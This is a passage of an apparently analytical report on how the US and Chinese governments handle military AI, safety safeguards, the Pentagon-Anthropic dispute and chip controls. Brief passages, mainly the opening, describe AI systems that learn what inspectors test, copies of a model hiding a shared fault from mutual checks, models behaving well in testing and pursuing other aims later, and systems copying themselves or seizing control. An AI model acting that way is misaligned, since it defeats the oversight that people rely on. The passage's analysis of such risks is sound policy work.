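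All of these records also concern equipment that could not resist its operators. Unlike a bad pipe joint, an advanced AI system might learn what inspectors will test. If a project used copies of one model to check one another, the copies could all have the same fault and a reason to hide it.

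## What the United States government is doing

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy on 9 January in a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. The memorandum shows more plainly than most official documents how the American armed forces weigh speed against caution. But it covers buying and using models that companies have already trained, so it is only indirect evidence of how the same officials would run a project to train a model.

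### The January memorandum

Hegseth describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and orders the whole department to become "AI-first". Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" lead the effort:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking targets.
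- Ender's Foundry speeds up military simulation.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons within hours.
- Project Grant concerns deterrence, which Hegseth wants to be less static.
- GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

Each project has a single leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to show users a first version. The department's AI office also ranks a wider set of projects by speed and impact.

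Hegseth wants the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and has made this a main criterion for future purchases. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. By early July, new contracts for AI services had to include terms allowing "any lawful use".

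Thirty days is not long to learn how a new model fails. The Navy can study one class of submarine for decades, yet it found 3,000 doubtful pipe joints too late for the *Thresher*. Hegseth also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing among the obstacles, though he could mean that he wants to remove obstacles to testing.

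The memorandum requires officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it, how it affects missions and how "objective" its answers are. The unclassified text does not require them to count errors or near misses. A project leader could therefore look good in every monthly report while faults accumulated, much as the Army was pleased with the Patriot after 1991.

### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

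One sentence in the memorandum bears directly on loss of control. Hegseth writes that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he does not define alignment anywhere in the memorandum.

If he means it as AI researchers do, he is telling the armed forces to use systems that may not do what their operators intend. But the sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and cycle times, so he might only mean that some offices will be poorly coordinated with others while the department moves quickly.

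Other officials' remarks suggest that they also consider a model misaligned if it refuses orders. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that the department could not have a supplier's policy preference "baked into the model", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. The memorandum likewise rules out models with ideological "tuning" or usage policies that limit lawful military work. Officials who think this way have good reason to pay for obedience, which is also a large part of what safety researchers want. However, work on removing refusals would not reveal whether a model that obeyed every order during testing would pursue something else once it could.

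On any of these readings, Hegseth decided that slowness was the greater risk before anyone had measured the risks. For the director with a rival three months behind, the right choice depended on the size of the lead and the chance that the model was misaligned. A rule that slowness is always the greater risk takes neither into account. The rule may well be right for software that sorts maintenance records, where mistakes do little harm and people can undo them, but it is much harder to defend for a system that people might be unable to stop.

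### The safeguards that remain

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It has never banned such weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development starts, and a slightly different group of three to approve them again before the armed forces field them. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need". A separate law requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

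On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force.

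The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to have been published by early December, so the old rules apparently still apply. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict they are in practice because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review. A looser directive that required senior review for fewer weapons would also make the law on waivers less useful, because officials would have fewer waivers to report.

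NSPM-11 calls for some caution. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises that systems in the field will be "robust, steerable, controllable" and that someone will be accountable for them. The effect of these promises will depend on the detailed rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, the memorandum directs two government bodies to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and rescinds the one President Biden signed in October 2024.

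A framework that Biden's officials issued alongside that memorandum prohibited agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether that prohibition outlived the memorandum. Congress separately declared, in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. That declaration still stands, but it is a statement of policy and contains no penalty. Hegseth's January memorandum does not mention nuclear launch. Human control of nuclear weapons probably has wider support than any other safeguard, and officers who want their weapons to obey the president have no reason to oppose it.

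The independent test office has lost the most. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone outside the weapons programmes would judge whether new equipment worked in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and ended its contractor support. The Barrier Removal Board cannot abolish the office's duties, because they come from a statute, but the remaining staff have to cover every major weapon in the armed forces as well as AI.

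Other parts of the department are now designing their own tests. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic weapons. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the work of setting it up, called Project Agincourt, should finish by October 2027, and its leaders issued new near-term deadlines two months after the announcement. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the command's leaders want to expand or cut systems based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat, and promise not to declare anything ready "on paper".

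Trials with real troops expose common faults but are likely to miss rare ones. In 2003 the Patriot missile system shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. A weapon with that error rate would have a 95 percent chance of completing a trial of 1,000 friendly flights without shooting one down.

A Senate committee's version of the command would have its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The people who wanted the weapons would then decide whether the weapons passed testing, which is the arrangement SUBSAFE was designed to prevent. Rickover's successors also hold both responsibilities, but they do not answer to anyone who ranks projects by speed.

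Some lower-ranking officials are writing careful rules. Guidance from the Pentagon's chief information officer, in force since 8 September, treats code written by AI as unverified. A person must review and approve any change AI makes to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The guidance came eight months after the same department's January memorandum. Its precautions are useful and ordinary, similar to those software engineers had long applied to code written by people.

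### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first to seriously resist the demand for "any lawful use", refusing within weeks to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Claude was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safeguards row* reports that in February an unnamed official said the Pentagon might declare the company a supply chain risk and make it "pay a price". Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic little, since its annual revenue was about $14 billion. The label was a larger threat because it would stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work.

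Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that mass surveillance is incompatible with democracy even where the law allows it. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons, but he did not reject such weapons in principle. He wrote that the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

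The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing people from targeting decisions, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). If so, it agreed with Anthropic about what the military should do that year, but they disagreed about who could change that later. Anthropic thought the last contract wording it received would let officials ignore the limits whenever they liked.

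On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth ordered officials to apply the label and gave them six months to phase Claude out. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two laws. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

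The courts then reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin noticed the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, even though the label treated the company as a suspected saboteur. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the label under the other law, by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude was a security risk because its built-in restrictions had several times stopped it from doing what government users asked. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that the president and the secretary should decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a contractor's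 "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Part of the majority's reasoning would apply to any company that trains and updates a model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already installed on military systems. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send altered updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. An official who followed this reasoning to its conclusion would want the government to train its own models.

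Removing Claude took longer than Hegseth had ordered, and the armed forces used it in the war against Iran for months after their department had formally declared it a risk to national security. By 10 September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, Michael told reporters, and he called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had used Claude until the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

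Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's ruling blocks the label under one law, but the label still stands under the other, so for now the Pentagon can exclude Claude.

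Other parts of the government have been friendlier to Anthropic. Trump met Amodei twice in one week around the end of September, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić*. Anthropic has since given vetted public-sector teams access to its most capable cybersecurity model through a government cloud service. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), participants in its earlier pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. The mathematical models of races treat a state as one player with one view of the risk, which does not describe this government very well.

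OpenAI, one of the companies that replaced Anthropic, says its Pentagon contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If this is true, the Pentagon can accept such limits in some form, despite the January memorandum. The fight with Anthropic may have been mostly about who interprets the limits and Anthropic's public defiance.

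The Pentagon had a reasonable case for rejecting a supplier's software if it could block tasks during a war. Commanders made a similar case against locks on nuclear bombs, but civilian leaders had the authority to overrule them. Anthropic had only a contract, and the Pentagon could replace the company within about seven months. This suggests that a company's safeguards will not restrain a determined military customer for long unless its competitors insist on the same ones or Congress requires them.

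### The Genesis Mission and the "Super Intelligence" Office

The order that created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It directed the Energy Department to build a shared computing platform and use it to train scientific models, which are much narrower than the general-purpose models that companies sell. Hegseth's January memorandum commits the Pentagon to supporting the platform so that troops and weapons developers get the "full benefit" of its computing power and discoveries.

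This gives the government its own computers, data and research staff, and an established link to military users, though it is still some distance from a national project to build AGI. A later administration that wanted to train a frontier model could build on these resources, and the first outward sign might be only a change in what the computers were running.

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the "Super Intelligence" Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, promised to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". According to ExecutiveGov, the office's programmes, contracts and partnerships continue unchanged, including the Maven intelligence platform, a data platform and GenAI.mil. The new name and Stanley's promise therefore may not reflect a plan to build a system with a decisive strategic advantage.

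Trump has also formed a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is supposed to report on AI's risks and opportunities by around the start of February 2027, 120 days after its announcement on 4 October. Clayton's appointment suggests a focus on foreign adversaries, an intelligence chief's main concern. But the intelligence agencies may also know the most about how American AI systems misbehave, because the National Security Agency runs the voluntary tests of new models that Trump approved in June.

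### The state as a brake

The federal government has also asked AI companies to be more careful. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Accord has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
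2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

Like SUBSAFE, the arrangement separates builders from checkers. Unlike SUBSAFE, which can keep a ship in port, it gives nobody in the four layers an explicit right to stop a training run or a release. The Accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no government auditor and no common method of testing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that several executives who came to the White House that day, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, did not sign.

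On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the companies' promises. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors are due a month before the standards, but the deadlines still make the promises easier to check.

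The Accord covers companies but not the government's own use of AI. In September the White House asked developers to watch for poor alignment, eight months after Hegseth told the armed forces to tolerate it. These positions are compatible if officials expect companies to solve the problem before the military receives a model. A state-owned project would have no outside company to do this, and no federal document yet specifies who would check its models for poor alignment.

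Many people inside the industry want the government to go further. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking it to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wanted governments to be able to slow down together if they later decided to, and did not ask for an immediate stop. Governments currently lack this ability, which Hastings-Woodhouse's verification project would help provide.

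Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. The law would let the government block training runs it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* puts this wait at 14 days, rising as models improve, while other reports put it at 60 to 90 days. Amodei opposes a general pause.

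The power to block training would be the strongest of these measures because it would apply before a dangerous model existed. The wait is meant to slow an intelligence explosion. If each model took four months to build its successor, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to six months. If AI later cut the building time to one month, the same wait would triple the cycle to three months, so it would slow development most when people most needed time to examine what they had made.

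Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable because large laboratories can afford evaluators and lawyers, and a rule that slows everyone keeps the current leaders ahead. But the plan would let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, and a company that only wanted to burden its rivals could have asked for rules less dangerous to itself.

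Anthropic also delayed the start of its next large training run by six weeks, from November until at least January, to improve security and its work on alignment, though no law required it to. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 employees to safety-related work and that Amodei put its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to 12 months. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and American competitors are only a few months away. The delay is a counterexample to the claim that commercial pressure always prevents a pause, but it is short, no particular incident prompted it, and the company chose it and can end it when it likes.

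Some members of Congress would go much further than the companies. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* objects that the list of traits would make some of today's AI illegal. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Amodei, the head of one of the largest AI companies, wants to slow down much the same kind of development.

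By late 2026, the loudest requests for binding limits came from companies, their employees and parts of Congress, while the executive branch preferred voluntary limits. This counts against the idea that a government will be more careful than a company simply because it has no profits to protect. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because industry is divided and a chief executive who asks for regulation may want the government to solve a problem that no company can solve alone. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, for example, helped talk Trump out of a 90-day review in May.

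### Practice, and what a new president could change

The Pentagon's use of AI lags well behind what its documents describe. One official told Vincent in September that a task that took four hours on government computers took 20 minutes at home with a private subscription to Claude. The official could not build agents or connect a model to an inbox on GenAI.mil. ExecutiveGov counts more than 100,000 custom agents there, so people evidently use the word "agent" for very different things. The phase-out of Claude missed its deadline by more than five weeks, and the revised weapons directive was at least three months late.

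This kind of slowness gives people more time to notice problems, but it is a poor substitute for caution. Claude stayed in use because it was deeply embedded in Maven and hard to remove, and a model that turned out to be dangerous would be hard to withdraw for the same reason. If officials needed seven months to remove a model that the secretary wanted gone, they could not count on removing a misaligned one quickly.

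Much of the current policy is specific to this administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Biden's memorandum also called for the United States to lead in AI and for the armed forces to use it, but its full title included fostering "safety, security, and trustworthiness" (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*). Both presidents wanted to stay ahead of rivals, but Biden attached more conditions to that goal, and another president could restore them as quickly as Trump removed them.

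Before Hegseth took office, the directive on autonomous weapons already allowed a waiver for urgent military need, and the Pentagon was reluctant to discuss its reviews. Judges have long deferred to presidents in wartime. A president who wants to move fast will therefore usually find a lawful way to do so, though none of this forces a government to be careless.

Biden's memorandum lasted 19 months. The test office has lost half its staff but has survived since 1983 because only Congress can abolish it. Reagan's order on naval reactors lasted because Congress turned it into law. A national project to build superintelligence could easily outlast the presidency it began under, and any safeguard that depended on a presidential memorandum might disappear before the project ended.

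## What China is doing and how the two countries react to each other

American officials usually justify developing AI quickly by pointing to China. After visiting Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was first in AI, China was second, and "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But Chinese plans are mostly about using AI everywhere and much less about building superintelligence, so the two countries may both want to lead in AI without racing towards the same thing.

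### Plans, laboratories and money

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption instead, with more than 70 percent of the country to be using AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It sets no date for AGI. Chessen and Martell expect the advantage in AI to go to whoever applies it best, and Chinese planners seem to hold much the same view.

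In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so foreign readers can interpret the statement as a call to pursue AGI or as nothing unusual. Two years later President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China's AI work should be self-reliant and focus on applications.

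At least one state-backed Chinese laboratory, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has AGI as its stated goal. It opened in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu, who had returned from a professorship in Los Angeles. In March 2023 Zhu urged the government to give AGI the status of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. There is no public sign that Beijing took up the idea. Zhu made his proposal 20 months before the US commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He doubts that large language models lead to AGI, and his institute is best known for developing a simulated child.

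Another state-backed laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was briefly closer to the frontier. In 2021 it announced a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers set in training) as OpenAI's GPT-3. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since taken the lead.

The Chinese state's spending on AI models looks small by American standards. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), the same month that OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The fund is only part of state support, since Chinese cities also offer AI companies subsidised computing, land and electricity, and nobody has a reliable total. Beijing has put far more central money into the hardware that AI needs than into AI itself. The national fund for computer chips raised 344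 billion yuan in its third round in 2024, almost six times the size of the AI fund.

### The armed forces

China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and at the 2022 party congress Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent weapons. Researchers at CSET estimated in 2021 that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old, but no good public one has replaced it.

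In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the PLA wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends, as the Patriot crews did in Iraq. Hegseth also wants to make decisions faster than the enemy. When two armies each try to decide faster than the other, both have less time to notice a mistake, even if neither builds anything close to AGI.

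None of this is strong evidence of a military project to build superintelligence, since drones, target recognition and faster planning are all possible with much weaker systems. It is also hard to judge how careful the PLA is. Outsiders know about American failures with the Patriot because the Pentagon's own advisers and psychologists wrote about them, and senators can publish letters asking how a weapons directive will change. Very few documents like these are available for China.

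China's diplomats have asked for human control of weapons, but in terms that would barely restrict the PLA. In UN talks in 2018, China supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but defined them so narrowly that a weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding plan for responsible military AI at a conference in Seoul, but China declined.

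### Rules on keeping AI under control

"Always under human control" has been a set phrase in Chinese diplomacy since at least October 2023, when Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. He used it again at the White House in September 2026 and in Shenzhen two months later, so it was not a concession to American negotiators. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) cites a US official who thought the September remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology.

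In 2024, a Chinese standards committee warned in its AI safety framework that future systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. The framework is nonbinding guidance.

China's binding rules on generative AI deal mostly with content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow these rules, and those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their models. Much of the testing checks whether a model will produce politically forbidden text. The rules exempt models that a company or institute develops without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a very dangerous system that a laboratory trained and kept in-house.

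Chinese regulators can therefore keep a model off the market, which American regulators cannot, and they have used this power mainly to protect the party's control of information. Like the Pentagon, they are focused on a near-term threat, though a different one. Their approval system could still prove useful, because a government that already reviews models has the staff and experience to add tests for loss of control more easily than one starting from nothing. The party also tolerates no rival centre of power, so it has an obvious reason to fear an AI system that might become one.

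### Is China racing to superintelligence?

People who think China is pursuing AGI can point to its companies' stated goals. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has called AGI the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only the beginning and the final aim was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. The Chinese government supports these companies, wants AI for its military, and reportedly advised leading AI researchers in 2025 not to travel to the United States. It could also take over the companies' work with far fewer legal obstacles than the US government would face.

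Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, takes the opposite view in the book chapter *The most dangerous fiction*. He distinguishes ordinary technological competition from a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance, and concludes that the story of China running such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China does not appear to be racing, "at any rate in public". They add that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

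They also suspect a financial motive, because much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and in past arms races, groups with inside information and something to sell exaggerated the foreign threat. The suspicion is reasonable. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the data company Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company competes directly with Chinese labs, called for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". But people can profit from a claim that is true. The missile gap was false because the Soviet Union had four missiles. If it had built 500, the claim would have been true even though American manufacturers stood to gain from it.

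Much of the disagreement is about whether "China" means its companies or its government. Several Chinese companies plainly want to build AGI first, but there is little evidence that the government shares this aim. It has let companies publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download, which it probably would not do if it expected superintelligence to decide who rules the world. The adoption targets and the modest AI fund are also consistent with a government that is not trying to build AGI first.

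Both sides of the debate seem to give too little weight to China's shortage of advanced chips when they interpret this evidence. A country that could not win a contest of computing power would sensibly concentrate on applications whether or not it wanted superintelligence. Liang said in 2024 that his company's difficulty had never been money but the ban on chips. China's behaviour therefore reflects what it can do as well as what it wants, and might change if the shortage ended. Public documents also cannot rule out a secret project, although one large enough to matter would need chips that Chinese companies are visibly short of.

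American developers often assume that China will never slow down. In *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the head of a Beijing AI safety organisation, the host describes policy discussions with staff at leading labs that started from this assumption. As in RAND's model, a country that is sure its rival won't slow down will accelerate too, so the assumption can cause a race even if it was wrong at first.

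### Chip controls and China's response

Chips are the best test so far of whether the two countries are caught in a security dilemma. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. According to Transformer, it did so partly because officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that when he arrived in 2021, he already believed that computing power was central to AI and that AI was central to national security, but he could not prove it.

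Beijing saw the controls as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy. Xi complained about them to Biden in person in November 2024, saying that "small yard, high fences", American officials' phrase for strict controls on a few technologies, was no way for a major country to behave. The United States added more controls the next month, and a day later China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States.

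American export controls probably made China's effort to build its own chip industry much more urgent, but they cannot have caused it, because China set up its national chip fund in 2014, long before the controls. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to accept worse ones from Chinese suppliers until they could no longer count on buying American chips.

In December 2025 Trump relaxed one restriction by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks those chips are probably many years behind. The low number of orders is the most telling evidence that China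 wants more than computing power, because otherwise it would have bought as many H200s as it could. Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if America refuses to sell, and Chinese commentators had been making the same point in July (Asia Times, 2026).

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, is also the lead American official on relations with China, so he was restricting China's access to computing power while arranging safety talks with it. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling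 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the meeting went ahead.

This is a security dilemma, but a limited one. China responded to US chip controls by developing its own chips and restricting metal exports but, as far as anyone can tell, not by starting a crash programme to build AGI.

Whether the export controls make a dangerous race more or less likely depends on how long they work. While they work, they lengthen the American lead, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. Once they stop working, the United States may be worse off, because an agreement to limit AI could be harder to check. One proposal for checking such an agreement relies on mechanisms built into the chips, which are easier to arrange if both countries use chips from the same few manufacturers. If China fills its data centres with chips of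 its own design, American inspectors would have to trust Chinese hardware or find another method.

### How Chinese advances changed American policy

China's actions have also influenced American policy, though less clearly. A year after China's 2017 plan, Congress created a National Security Commission on AI, which devoted much of its final report to competition with China. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a fraction of the price, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. His administration then blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, allowed them again in July, and later approved the stronger H200. Concern for Nvidia's sales influenced the decisions to loosen controls at least as much as any theory of superintelligence did. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the United States has not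 consistently behaved like a country in a race either.

Chinese progress has had a clearer effect on American safety rules. Fear of losing time to China helped defeat the 90-day review of new models in May 2026, although Chinese officials had done nothing to bring this about. Bessent likewise said after Shenzhen that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

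### How China might receive an American national project

The Commission's November 2024 proposal for an American Manhattan Project could have served as an early warning to China, but public Chinese policy does not seem to have changed as a result. The AI Plus plan, released nine months later, still focused on adoption. This offers little reassurance that China would not react to a real project, because Washington never adopted the proposal and a foreign government has little reason to react to a recommendation in an annual report.

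On a two-week trip to China, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, heard that the country had plenty of technical skill but lacked the money and the will for a large push towards AGI. He asked what might prompt the government to make such a push, and most people did not know. One suggestion was that a high-profile project led by the US government would do so fastest, especially if its declared purpose was American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could be self-defeating, and that anyone who wants the United States to keep its lead would do better to keep quiet.

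This is very weak evidence. Todd reported informal conversations with people he happened to meet, who were guessing how their own government would react to something that had not happened. Most of them had no ideas about this, and the key suggestion was only one idea. They may also have preferred to tell an English-speaking visitor that China was peaceful unless provoked. But the conclusion fits both the security dilemma and what China did about chips, and nobody has offered better evidence that China would instead ignore such a project or be frightened out of competing.

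China's reaction to the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 is harder to judge. The strategy is official policy and openly describes a race. But the PLA had already been pursuing intelligent warfare for years, so Hegseth's memorandum would have given it little reason to change direction, though perhaps a reason to move faster. There is no clear public sign of a response, but a military response would probably be secret and might take years to show up in equipment.

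### What the two governments have put in writing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024. The talks apparently did not cover decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over those decisions. Both governments included this in their published summaries of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had not taken this position before. The summaries also called for care in developing military AI.

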